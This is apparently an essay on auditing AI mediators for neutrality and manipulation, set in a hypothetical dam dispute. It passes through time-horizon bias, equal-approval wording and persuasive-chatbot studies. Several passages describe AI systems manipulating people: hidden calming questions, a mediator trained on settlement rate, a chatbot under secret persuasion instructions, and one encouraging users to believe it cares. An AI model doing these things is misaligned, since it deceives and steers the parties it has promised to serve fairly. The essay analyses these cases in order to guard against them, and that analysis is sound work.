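The mediator should also settle in advance how the exercise ends. Anyone may stop without giving a reason, and if the chatbot experiment is a guide, about one person in six won't argue the other side's case even after agreeing to. The mediator should stop the exercise if someone starts to caricature the other side, if someone becomes distressed, or if one side quotes the other's role-play as an admission ("you said yourself that the dam should go"). It should also stop once both sides understand each other and still want the same July water, because another round would only repeat what they already know. An AI mediator that keeps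 a transcript has to mark which lines people spoke in a role, or it may wrongly report in its next summary that the farmers now want the dam removed.

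## Testing whether a future question favours one side

People in a role reversal know they are playing a part, but people discussing a question about the future are much less likely to think about its date. A farmer and a delegate who agree to talk about 2056 may never ask why the mediator chose 2056 over 2036, even though that choice can decide which of them has the better argument. Questions can favour a side in other ways too, so somebody should test each one before a mediator uses it.

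### Three kinds of neutrality

A mediator is neutral in conduct if it treats both sides alike. It is neutral as perceived if both sides think it is fair. It is neutral in result if its involvement doesn't push the outcome towards one side for reasons that have nothing to do with the merits. A mediator can pass one of these tests and fail another:

| What happens in the dam dispute | Conduct | Perception | Result |
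|---|---|---|---|
| The mediator asks both sides, in the same words, what they want for the valley over the next ten years. Nobody objects, but the short horizon makes removal look like a waste of money. | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The mediator warns anyone who uses an insult. The farmers use more insults, get most of the warnings and feel persecuted. The terms of the deal don't change. | Pass | Fail | Pass |
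| In private messages, the mediator asks the tribe for concessions and never asks the farmers. The tribe doesn't know this and refuses every request. | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Perception is the easiest of the three to measure, but it is a poor guide to the other two. In the charity experiment, many people praised facilitators that had apparently moved money away from a women's fund. Result is the hardest to measure, because nobody knows what the parties would have agreed to without the mediator.

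No system will pass all three tests perfectly. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that complete political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, but that an AI system can approximate it. Mediation doesn't strictly require neutrality. Stray, Yang and colleagues point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) that a mediator with close ties to a conflict can sometimes be effective. But people usually know about those ties, whereas nobody in the valley would know that an AI's choice of date was helping one side.

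### How the horizon changes the answer

Suppose that removing the dam and installing pumps costs 40 million dollars, spread over years 1 to 5. From year 8 onwards, removal brings the valley 3 million a year from fishing and from repairs that it no longer has to pay for. Ignoring interest and inflation, the balance after $H$ years, for any $H$ of at least 7, is

$$3(H - 7) - 40$$

million dollars.

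| Horizon | Benefits so far (millions) | Costs so far (millions) | Balance (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| 10 years | 9 | 40 | −31 |
| 20 years | 39 | 40 | −1 |
| 30 years | 69 | 40 | +29 |
| 50 years | 129 | 40 | +89 |

Removing the dam loses 31 million over ten years, breaks even in year 21, and gains 89 million over fifty years. Only the time horizon differs between the rows. Even a mediator who is equally polite to everyone therefore makes a choice about substance when setting the horizon, because a ten-year question gives the farmers the better argument and a fifty-year question gives it to the tribe.

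It also matters whether the question asks about a single year or a whole period. If the mediator asks people to picture only the year 2036, they will see 3 million in benefits and no costs, because the valley will have finished paying in 2031. Over the full ten years, removal will still be 31 million behind. The starting date matters too. If the work begins at once, removal is 29 million ahead by 2056, but if the agreement takes effect in ten years, removal is still 1 million behind in 2056.

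Economists usually discount future money, counting a dollar in 2056 as worth less than a dollar today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, with the costs spread evenly over the five years, the fifty-year gain shrinks from 89 million to about 3 million. An AI mediator that supplies a discount rate without saying so influences the result just as much as one that picks the horizon. The calculation also leaves out the government's treaty obligations to the tribe, which apply at any horizon.

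### Choosing dates more fairly

One remedy is for the mediator to ask what people want for the valley over the next 5, 20 and 50 years, vary the order of the questions from person to person, and report all the answers. This takes longer, but it shows both sides which of their disagreements depend on how far ahead they look. If a farmer opposes removal at 5 years but accepts it at 50, the dispute is partly about who pays during the early years, and a government grant might solve that.

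The parties can also choose the horizons themselves. Each side names one before it sees any figures, and the mediator uses both. The farmers might pick 15 years because their loans run that long, and the tribe might pick 50. A well-advised side will pick a date that suits it, but its choice is visible and the other side's date balances it. The mediator shouldn't average the two. The average of 10 and 50 years, for example, is 30 years, when removal is 29 million ahead, so using it would help the tribe while looking like a compromise.

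A third remedy is to pair the question about the future with a matching one about the past: "What did people here gain and lose when the government built the dam?" This brings in the broken treaty and lets a farmer talk about the father who planted the orchard. The question about the past has to reach back to before the dam. Asking about the valley 30 years ago, to match a question about 2056, would not go back far enough, because the dam was already standing.

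### Does the future suit liberals and the past conservatives?

A date might also favour a side because people with different politics react differently to talk of the past and the future. According to one line of research, environmental messages about the past appeal to conservatives, while the usual messages about the future appeal mainly to liberals. If the same is true of questions, a question about 2056 might put off conservative farmers before anyone has discussed the dam.

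The idea comes from *Past-focused environmental comparisons promote proenvironmental outcomes for conservatives* (Baldwin and Lammers, 2016), which reports six studies. According to Nexus Media News, they involved more than 1,600 Americans. In one study, people looked at pairs of photographs, each showing a healthy landscape and a damaged one. Some saw them labelled "past" and "present", and others saw the same pictures labelled "present" and "future". In another, described in Scientific American, people divided 50 cents between two fictional charities, one promising to restore the Earth to its healthier past state and the other to prevent future damage. Conservatives responded better to past-focused environmental messages and gave more to the charity that emphasized the past.

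Other researchers have mostly been unable to replicate this result. Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2021), in *Do past-focused environmental messages promote pro-environmentalism to conservatives?*, twice reran an experiment that used a written appeal. Stanley, Klas and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism*, twice reran the one that used photographs. Reid used messages, pictures and charities, and added a version that combined the past and the future.

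| Replication | People | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, two experiments | 538 and 541 | Conservatives' attitudes were the same after either message. |
| Stanley and colleagues, United States | 535 | Conservatives were slightly more certain that the climate is changing after the "past" pictures. Their support for policies did not change. |
| Stanley and colleagues, United Kingdom | 1,102 | The labels made no detectable difference to conservatives. The 39 most left-wing people were less certain about climate change after the "past" pictures. |
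| Reid | 563 | No version changed general attitudes. People with more authoritarian views preferred appeals to the past and gave more to charities that used them. |

FORRT's public atlas of replications lists another failed replication of the 2016 paper, this one from 2024. The experiments by Kim, Stanley and their colleagues were much larger than the originals and could have detected quite small effects, so bad luck is unlikely to explain their failure to replicate the results.

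Another paper by the same two psychologists, Lammers and Baldwin's *Past-Focused Temporal Communication Overcomes Conservatives' Resistance to Liberal Political Ideas* (2018), has fared better. It applied the idea to gun control, immigration, criminal justice and other issues. Across its studies, linking a liberal idea to a better past reduced the disagreement between liberals and conservatives by 30% to 100%, compared with linking it to a better future. FORRT's entry on the paper lists one replication, from 2021, and records it as successful. That replication covered only one of the paper's experiments, so the effect is plausible for some issues but far from established.

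Later work from the same laboratory also supports the idea. Schulte (2024), in *Bridging the Divide*, a dissertation supervised by Lammers, reports that presenting COVID-19 measures as a return to the past modestly reduced conservatives' opposition. This evidence should count for somewhat less because it doesn't come from an independent laboratory. Stanley and colleagues cite a finding that psychology replications succeed 92% of the time when the original authors take part and 65% of the time when they don't.

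The mixed results may depend on who seems to be speaking. *The impact of perceived partisanship on climate policy support* (Herberz, Brosch and Hahnel, 2023) reports three experiments with 2,012 people. Talking about the past made a messenger seem more conservative. Conservatives then liked the messenger and the message more, and liberals liked them less. The effect of the time frame appeared only when people knew the messenger's party. An AI mediator has no party, but it may still sound as if it has chosen a side if it asks only about the past or only about the future.

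A mediator has no good reason to guess people's politics and then ask conservatives about the past and liberals about the future. The effect is unreliable, and in the 2018 paper it disappeared when people thought carefully about the message, which is what a mediator wants them to do. It also worked only on conservatives, since talking about the future did not make liberals more willing to support conservative ideas. All of these experiments tested messages that promoted a policy, not open questions to people in a dispute.

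The dam dispute also shows why the results transfer badly. In the photograph experiment, both sets of labels led to the same conclusion, that people should protect nature. In the valley, "Should the river go back to how it was?" is the tribe's position phrased as a question. Conservative farmers may well be fond of the past, but probably of a time when the valley already had orchards.

Some evidence supports asking about both the past and the future. Reid found that people across the political spectrum often liked the combined version at least as much as the others, and Schulte reports that focusing on the past made people less hostile towards political opponents and more willing to compromise. Neither study tested a mediator, but both results make the matching question about the past look more promising.

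### Asking both sides to approve the question

A mediator can ask people on both sides whether a question seems fair instead of guessing. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes that an AI should answer a controversial question so that the same percentage of people on each side say the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible. He calls this "maximum equal approval". A mediator could apply the same rule to the wording of its own questions.

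Suppose it drafts three, and shows them to farmers and members of the tribe:

| Wording | Farmers who approve | Tribal members who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "How can the valley keep its orchards and improve the river by 2036?" | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| B: "What should the valley be like in 2036 and in 2076, if the government keeps its promises to everyone who lives there?" | 65% | 65% | 0 |
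| C: "What should happen to the valley?" | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The formal version of the rule, which Stray and colleagues set out, has two steps. First, throw out any option if another one does better with one side and at least as well with the other. This eliminates C, because B does better with both sides. The options that remain are called the Pareto frontier, written $\mathcal{P}$. A stays because more farmers approve of it than of B, and B stays because more members of the tribe do. Second, choose the remaining option with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

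$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \left| s_1(y) - s_2(y) \right|$$

A has a gap of 30 points and B has a gap of 0, so the rule picks B. Both steps are necessary because equality alone couldn't distinguish B from C, and average approval alone couldn't distinguish A from B, which both average 65%.

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on answers to questions about 20 divisive American issues, with 7,434 people. Participants said where they stood on an issue and then rated one AI answer without knowing which model had written it. Of the eight kinds of answer, the rule most often picked the one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the tradeoffs, which won on 60% of the issues. Its average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 on the conservative side and 0.69 on the liberal side. Answers that took a person's own side scored only slightly higher, at about 0.75.

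On abortion, however, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one-sided one. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought there weren't two sides to consider. The tribe may feel the same about a question that treats a treaty as one consideration among several. Participants also had nothing to lose by approving an answer. The valley's farmers have orchards at stake, so their approval may be harder to win.

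### Where equal approval can go wrong

The two sides may be very unequal. Suppose the valley has 900 farmers and 100 members of the tribe. If everyone's approval counted equally, A would win with 77% against 65% for B. Under Stray's rule the tribe counts as much as the farmers, and B wins. This is the best reply to the complaint that treating unequal sides equally preserves the existing order, but it deals only with unequal numbers. The rule doesn't correct for the farmers already having the water. Stray and colleagues also reply that people often dispute which side is more powerful, and that openly favouring one would drive the other away. They accept that one side's approval should perhaps sometimes count for more. Their replies are more convincing for the wording of a question than they would be for the terms of a settlement.

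It isn't always obvious who counts as a side. If five farmers demand that no question ever mention the fish, giving them equal weight would let them block almost anything. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that gives a place to every like-minded group above a certain size. With $n$ people and room for $k$ positions, a group needs at least $n/k$ members, so in a valley of 1,000 people with four positions, it would need 250. This would exclude the tribe as well as the five farmers. A mediator can't leave the decision to a formula, because the tribe's place in the talks comes from its treaty, not its size.

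People can also approve of something false. More farmers might approve of B if it left out the government's promises, and a version that called the treaty "alleged" might even balance the two sides' approval at a lower level. Andrew Hall, a political economist, told Stanford GSB that what people see as neutral may not be correct, and that they may not see what is correct as neutral. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a similar worry about the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 rule that required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. Critics said this kind of neutrality creates false equivalence and gives fringe views too much airtime.

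Stray and colleagues limit their test to questions of value. They expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards the truth, but they leave this for future research to test. Until then, a mediator can keep settled facts out of the vote by asking people to rate only wordings that are accurate about the treaty.

The most practical objection is that a side can coach its members. Suppose the farmers' association tells everyone to reject B, and farmers' approval of it drops from 65% to 30%. B's gap is now 35 points and A's is still 30, so the rule picks A, the wording the farmers wanted all along. One meeting would be enough to organize this in a valley where everyone knows everyone, though it would be hard to do in a national survey of strangers.

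To make coaching harder, the mediator can show each person only one wording, chosen at random, and collect the ratings privately before anyone knows the other wordings. It can also ask for ratings from farmers and members of tribes in other valleys, who have similar interests but no stake in this dam. If local farmers reject a wording that farmers elsewhere consider fair, the mediator should ask them why before relying on the ratings.

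### How even-handed are language models?

An AI mediator may also lean to one side, whatever question it asks. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people on the liberal side approved of the ordinary answers of four of the five models more than people on the conservative side did. The gap was largest for GPT, with approval of 0.72 on the liberal side and 0.60 on the conservative side. Grok was roughly balanced on average, but only because it leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others, so it could still favour one side in a particular dispute. All the models' ordinary answers got lower approval when the user's question was emotionally or politically charged, as most questions in a dispute are.

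AI companies and many researchers use a different method that doesn't need human raters. They give a model two matching requests, one for each side of an issue, and compare the responses. The paired prompts Anthropic published in 2025 cover 60 broad categories and nine types of task, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). *Clash of Languages* (2026) explains that a second model then grades each pair on whether the two responses are equally good, whether the first model refused either request, and how much each response hedges with caveats and opposing arguments. For the dam, an auditor could ask for the best case for removal and the best case for repair, and check whether one comes with twice as many warnings.

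*Clash of Languages* finds that a model's neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. So if the tribe writes to the mediator in its own language and the farmers write in English, each side may be dealing with a slightly different mediator.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tests for bias that is harder to see. It pairs subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides of politics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and has a model argue for and against each one. Researchers compare how warmly the model writes and how much help it gives. A mediator that never took a position could still fail this test if it summarized the farmers' worries sympathetically and the tribe's in formal, detached language.

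The evaluation closest to mediation is probably *Polistemics* (2026), which tests models as sources of information about political parties. When given good information, the models treated German parties almost equally, and each party scored between 94% and 99%. The gaps grew when the information was imperfect. In the worst case, with information missing, one model (Qwen) scored 28 percentage points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the others. The differences came mostly from how faithfully the models reported the information they had and how well they conveyed uncertainty, and little from open partiality.

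The valley's farmers have loan agreements, harvest records and an engineer's report, while part of the tribe's case may rest on what grandparents said about the river. A mediator with no political leaning could represent the farmers accurately and the tribe badly because it had better documents from them.

None of this shows how a model behaves over a long conversation between two people who are angry with each other. The companies also keep releasing new models, so a good score for last spring's model suggests only that the current one might pass.

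### An audit in four steps

Anyone who plans to use an AI mediator in a dispute can audit it first. The steps below begin with tests that need no participants, so that a badly biased system never reaches the parties.

The auditor can test for bias by swapping the parties' names in transcripts from practice sessions and having the mediator respond to both versions. If the line is "I'm not discussing this again until spring," and the mediator asks a farmer what would make an earlier date possible but tells the delegate to be more flexible, the name has changed the response. This works only with lines that either side could have written, because a farmer claiming treaty rights would confuse even an impartial mediator. The auditor should run each version perhaps 20 times, because a language model's responses vary, and should repeat the test in both languages and with some of each side's documents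 missing. The auditor should also check whether swapping the names changes the question the mediator chooses, including its time horizon.

**Counting requests for concessions.** Two people who don't know the purpose of the audit read all the mediator's messages, including the private ones, and mark every request for a concession. If 26 out of 40 requests go to the tribe, chance could easily explain it, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance only about twice in 1,000 tries. Requests within one session influence each other, so the auditor needs many sessions to be confident. The size of the requests matters as well. A mediator that asked the farmers to move a meeting and the tribe to give up a fishing season would not be even-handed, even though it made one request of each side.

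A mediator's conduct is easiest to audit when it follows fixed rules. In *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation*, Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues (2019) tested such a mediator with 48 pairs of Hebrew- and Arabic-speaking students, who created an illustrated story about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict together. If one student made more than 66% of the contributions, the program encouraged the other to take part. Both students saw every message in their own language, even when it was addressed to only one of them. The results were comparable to those of trained human mediators. A language model is much more flexible, but its designers could still give it a few such rules. A good first rule would be to show both sides every request for a concession.

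**Each side rates the wording blind.** Farmers and members of the tribe now rate the questions the mediator plans to ask, without knowing whether an AI, a person or the other side wrote them. The winner is then chosen by maximum equal approval. If 50 people on each side rate B and 65% of each group approve, the measured gap in approval is zero, but the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 700 people on each side, and the valley doesn't have that many members of the tribe. The auditor should therefore treat small differences between wordings as ties and use the ratings mainly to reject questions that one side clearly dislikes.

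**An auditor can compare how far each side moves.** Before and after a session, everyone marks a position on the 0-to-100 scale, where higher numbers favour removal. Suppose the farmers move from 20 to 35 and the tribe from 90 to 85. The farmers moved three times as far, but that doesn't prove the mediator was biased. If they moved because they learned that pumps could supply the orchards, the mediator did nothing wrong. Stray warns against using "no persuasion" as the test of neutrality, because a machine trained to leave everyone's opinion unchanged would have to hide good evidence, or even argue against it. In *Politically Neutral AI*, a 2025 research proposal, Stray plans to check whether people who change their minds move towards the better-supported arguments. An auditor can check this too by asking participants what changed their minds.

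The auditor can test this more directly by changing the horizon. If the farmers shift their position more than the tribe when the question is about fifty years from now, but the tribe shifts more when it is about ten years from now, the choice of date is probably responsible, since the evidence about the pumps is the same in both cases. The mediator should then show both sides how far each moved at each horizon and let them argue about which horizon should count.

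## Telling help from manipulation

A perfectly neutral mediator could still manipulate people. If it soothed the farmers and the tribe equally until both signed something they would have rejected with clear heads, both would have a complaint against the mediator, even though neither had gained an advantage over the other.

The exact complaint is harder to state. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the idea that manipulation gets a person to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. But good mediation often does that too, and so does any convincing argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery or as a kind of pressure. Each gives a different reason to worry about a mediator that asks about 2056 to cool tempers.

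### Influence that people don't notice

The first account defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's judgment instead of engaging it. Taken literally, this definition covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal messages. A delegate who answers a question about 2056, for example, is plainly using her judgment. Defenders of the account therefore tend to focus on what people notice. The philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum write that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

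Suppose an AI mediator's developers have found that people use fewer angry words after a question about a distant year. The mediator asks a delegate about 2056 whenever she brings up the disputed treaty, and she takes this for ordinary planning. This is hidden influence, because she doesn't know the question is meant to calm her. If the mediator explains why it is asking, she can decide for herself whether she wants to be calmer.

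Openness doesn't rule out manipulation, because nagging and guilt trips are obvious to their targets and still manipulative. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) uses an invented case to argue that people can also manipulate without damaging anyone's reasoning. Jacques has concluded that he would have no reason to live if God did not exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques considers them calmly, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin counts this as manipulation even though James used only arguments.

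An AI mediator could do something similar with less at stake. Suppose the company that runs it earns a fee for every settlement. The mediator tells the delegate that lawsuits take years, judges are unpredictable and fish numbers are falling. All of this is true and relevant, but the mediator leaves out that another tribe recently won a similar case. She reasons well from these facts, but the company chose which ones she heard.

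### Feelings that don't fit the facts

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Noggle proposed an influential version in 1996. A belief is faulty if it's false, and an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention is also faulty if the person focuses on something less relevant to the choice.

This is probably the most useful account for a mediator, because it raises the question of whether the anger is justified. Suppose the delegate is angry because the government broke a treaty, and a farmer is angry because he has heard a false rumour that the tribe plans to drain the reservoir this summer. A question about 2056 calms them both. The farmer loses anger that had no basis, although the mediator should simply have corrected the rumour. The delegate's anger fitted the facts, and without it she may pay less attention to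 the most important fact in the dispute. The same question could therefore help the farmer and manipulate the delegate, even if the mediator told them both why it was asking.

Even justified anger can make it harder to judge an offer. If the delegate is too furious to read one that would give her most of what she wants, calming her down helps her judge it. So a mediator should aim to help people consider offers properly, not to calm them for its own sake.

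Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether a feeling or reason is faulty. Some say the manipulator must regard it as faulty, but this is awkward to apply to a language model that may have no settled view of the treaty. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls the trickery account of manipulation the most influential but argues that it fails. On his own account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, manipulators are negligent, because they use a method without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. This fits an AI mediator trained on its settlement rate uncomfortably well, because even if nobody intends a trick, training favours questions that produce signatures, whether or not they show anybody a good reason to sign.

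### Pressure that stops short of force

Faden, Beauchamp and King, who wrote a history of informed consent in medicine, describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is a good idea, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. The three writers count such cases, which lie between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

An AI mediator would put similar pressure on the delegate if it asked her about 2056 for the third time and added that the farmers had already answered and everybody was waiting. It would do this without hiding anything or saying anything false. Software can also keep asking long after a human mediator would want to stop.

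Some influence of this kind is harmless. A mediator who starts with a joke about the weather does nothing wrong. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because he counts as manipulation much of what people do to put each other at ease. The more common view is that manipulation is wrong unless something about the situation excuses or outweighs it.

A mediator doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree on what manipulation is. Anne Barnhill, who has defended a version of the trickery account, suggests that for many practical purposes, defining manipulation matters less than finding the feature that prompted the accusation and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. For a question about 2056, the features to look for are a hidden purpose, a feeling that no longer fits the facts, and a mediator's unwillingness to accept a refusal.

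### Better conversations without new opinions

Experiments with AI have changed quite different things, and an AI mediator would be more justified in making some of these changes than others. The most innocent example is from October 2022, when Argyle and colleagues recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some pairs, the language model GPT-3 regularly offered one person three rewordings of a message they were about to send. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. People could send any of these, edit them or keep their own words, and they accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

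People whose partner received at least one suggestion from the AI benefited most. They rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, and scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect opponents' views. Opinions on gun laws moved no more than they did without the AI. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no lasting effect.

This is close to what a mediator should want, since people got on better and kept their opinions. But if someone chooses a kind sentence without meaning it, their partner feels understood by a person who hasn't understood them, which is a small deception. The experiment didn't vary whether partners knew which sentences GPT-3 had drafted. A mediator that offers this help in the valley should tell both sides that it does.

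### Chatbots that argue for the middle

Other researchers have set out to change opinions. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had 811 Americans talk to one of two chatbots for up to six minutes about support for Ukraine. They first marked their position from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win), and Walter excluded anyone who chose 4 (keep support at its current level). One chatbot had instructions, which participants could not see, to move people to 4 using fact-checked arguments. The other discussed the topic without trying to change anyone's mind.

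The persuading chatbot brought people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the other one. The gap between liberals' and conservatives' average positions shrank from 1.86 points to 1.58, although most people didn't change their answer. The effect was still detectable about a month later, in a survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study. People trusted and enjoyed the persuading chatbot less. It had no detectable effect on whether they copied a message to send to their representative in Congress.

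The comparison was not entirely neutral, because the second chatbot had instructions to make people more confident in their views. That probably matters little, since the gap between liberals and conservatives did not change among the people who talked to it.

The middle of the scale would be a poor goal for a mediator, though Walter's description of it as a natural, neutral reference point is reasonable for measuring polarization. If the farmers average 20 and the tribe 90 on the valley's 0-to-100 scale, moving everyone to 50 shifts the farmers by 30 points and the tribe by 40. The middle also has to stand for an actual policy, which might be keeping the dam while engineers carry out another study. The farmers would then have their water for as long as the study lasted. A mediator that steers people to the middle is therefore largely deciding the dispute.

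Walter's second experiment, on immigration, gives mediators a practical reason not to work this way. It compared the chatbot with a list of the same arguments and with human persuaders, who could earn a dollar for succeeding and were told not to reveal their goal. Among 838 people, Walter found no significant difference in how far the three moved opinions. So a mediator that wants both sides to know the best arguments can give everyone the same list, which they can inspect and dispute, with little or no loss of persuasive effect.

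### Listening and arguing have different effects

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, help distinguish what changes opinions from what changes feelings. In two experiments in early 2025, 1,035 American adults chatted with GPT-4o-mini, knowing it was an AI. Most discussed whichever of four issues, including gun regulation and the budget deficit, they held the most extreme view on, and the chatbot argued against them. One version of the chatbot was blunt, while another acknowledged their points, hedged its own and asked questions. A comparison group talked about firefighters.

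Both versions made people's positions less extreme than talking about firefighters did, by nearly the same amount (*d* = 0.28 for the blunt version and 0.27 for the one that listened). But people who talked to the listening version felt warmer towards human opponents than people who talked to the blunt one (*d* = 0.55) or chatted about firefighters (*d* = 0.23). They were also more willing than users of the blunt version to talk to someone who disagreed with them. Hruschka and Appel measured all this immediately after the chat.

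So the arguments seem to have changed people's opinions, and the listening seems to have improved their feelings. A mediator may well be able to keep the listening and drop the arguments, but nobody knows what listening alone would have done, because every chatbot that discussed politics in these experiments also argued.

The chatbot's warmth also deserves some suspicion. In the second experiment, people who talked to the listening chatbot reported more mutual warmth and concern with the AI, which partly explained why they judged human opponents less harshly on one of the two measures of feeling. Hruschka and Appel acknowledge that an AI can't return such feelings. A mediator that encourages the delegate to believe it cares about her is using a false belief to calm her, even if the result is pleasant.

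### Why the refugee dialogues are persuasion

*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,358 people in the United Kingdom and Kenya. Some participants talked to a chatbot that asked them to consider what refugees feel. Others played a refugee in scenes such as leaving home or arriving at a border, and described what they thought and felt. Further groups answered questions about their own values, received corrections of common misconceptions, read a flyer, or chatted about cats and dogs.

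The table shows how much more support rose after the two emotional dialogues than after the chat about pets, in percentage points.

| | Support for refugees | Support for policies that help them |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, United Kingdom | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Role-play, United Kingdom | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| Empathy, Kenya | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Role-play, Kenya | 12.6 | 6.0 |

General impressions of refugees, such as how warm or trustworthy they seemed, did not measurably change. The third experiment, again in the United Kingdom, followed people for two weeks. At the end, those who had done the role-play scored 5.9 points higher on support for refugees and 9.6 points higher on policy than those who had talked about pets, but neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several dialogues at once. The effect may have lasted, but the experiment was too small to show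 whether it did.

Many people will welcome these results, but the dialogues are still persuasion, because the researchers chose the desired opinion in advance, designed the scenes to promote it and measured success by how far people moved towards it. Nobody played a tenant worried that new arrivals would push up the rent. Bashardoust and colleagues are open about this, and suggest that governments and aid organizations could use the dialogues to build support for refugees.

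Persuasion isn't always manipulation. Asking people to imagine a refugee's journey may draw their attention to something that matters, much as the Golden Rule does. Participants also knew they were talking to a language model, although they could know this without knowing what the conversation was meant to change. An aid organization has every right to argue its case, but a mediator doesn't, because it has promised both parties that it won't take sides.

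In the valley, the equivalent would be a chatbot that asked farmers to imagine a day on a river without salmon but never asked the delegate to imagine a meeting with the bank. If it did both, and each side agreed to this beforehand and corrected the scenes about itself, the exercise would be much closer to role reversal.

### Five checks

A mediator, or someone auditing it, can look for manipulation directly. The five checks below are a proposal and not an established test.

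| Check | The mediator fails if |
|---|---|
| Does the effect survive telling people the purpose? | Most of the effect disappears once people know why the mediator is asking about the future. |
| Can the parties refuse the new question? | The mediator keeps asking after a refusal, or a refusal costs a party something in the talks. |
| Does the mediator return to the original question? | The talks end without an answer to it and without a joint decision to leave it open. |
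| Do the parties still endorse the agreement weeks later? | Either side would no longer sign, and no new fact explains why. |
| Can they state what they gave up? | A party leaves out or misdescribes an important concession. |

For the first check, the mediator could say, "I'd like to ask about 2056. People may argue less angrily about a distant date, but the treaty may also seem less urgent. Do you want to try it?" The developers would test the effect of this explanation beforehand on people outside the valley. They would explain the question's purpose to a random half, then ask everyone to rate how acceptable the same offer is. Suppose the future question raises the offer's rating by 12 points out of 100 among people who weren't told its purpose. If it raises the rating by 10 among those who were told, knowing the purpose made little difference. If it raises the rating by only 3, the question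 worked mainly because people didn't know its purpose.

Some evidence suggests that useful techniques would pass this check. In Bruneau and Saxe's experiment, being heard improved Palestinians' attitudes even though everyone knew the listeners were following instructions. But open pressure would also pass, and so might Gorin's scheming cousin, because his arguments would be just as good if Jacques knew about the inheritance. The company behind a mediator should therefore also disclose who pays it and whether it earns more when people settle.

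People in the gun-law experiment rejected about a third of GPT-3's suggestions, which is good evidence that they felt free to refuse. If nobody refuses a mediator's question, the question may be a good one, or people may be afraid of looking difficult. The mediator should accept the first refusal and carry on with the parties' own question. It should also keep the refusal out of its summaries, because a line like "the tribe declined to discuss the future" would make the delegate look like the obstacle.

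Returning to the original question ensures that the parties discuss whatever the new one left out. After the discussion of 2056, the mediator asks again whether the dam should come out and what the government owes the tribe for breaking the treaty. The parties don't have to agree on the answers. They might decide to share the summer water now and leave the dam to a court. That result is legitimate if both sides chose it, but not if the treaty just never came up again.

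The fourth check is best done about a month after the session, because the warmer feelings in the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues had mostly faded by then. The mediator asks each person privately whether they would sign again and, if not, why. If a farmer has changed his mind because a drought has begun, that isn't evidence of manipulation. Ideally, the agreement becomes binding only after this check, and the interim release of water for the fish continues until then so that the delay doesn't harm the tribe. Passing the check proves less than failing it, because Walter's chatbot, which had hidden instructions, also had an effect that lasted a month.

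For the last check, each party writes down from memory what it gave up and what it got, before seeing any AI summary. Suppose the delegate writes that the tribe will wait until 2036 for a decision on removal, but in the text the tribe agrees not to ask for removal before 2056. She has agreed to something she doesn't know about. The parties need to reopen that clause, whatever caused the mistake.

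### Every question has a frame

A developer might reply that this criticism unfairly singles out questions about the future. Every question frames a dispute in some way, including "Should the dam come out?" If no question is neutral, the developer may as well choose one that calms people down.

Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how somebody presents a choice, make the same argument. A doctor describing an operation has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the story of a man riding a packed subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. He isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable.

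The developer is right that keeping the parties' own question is also a choice. A mediator that keeps it because it favours the farmers is manipulating people just as much as one that changes it for that reason, so the five checks should apply to both keeping and changing the question. But a mediator has options that the man in the subway car didn't have. It can put the question in several ways, say what each brings out and hides, and let the parties choose. Seeing the alternatives makes it much harder for anyone to use a frame against them. The mediator can also ask both sides to approve the wording.

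### Calm without redress

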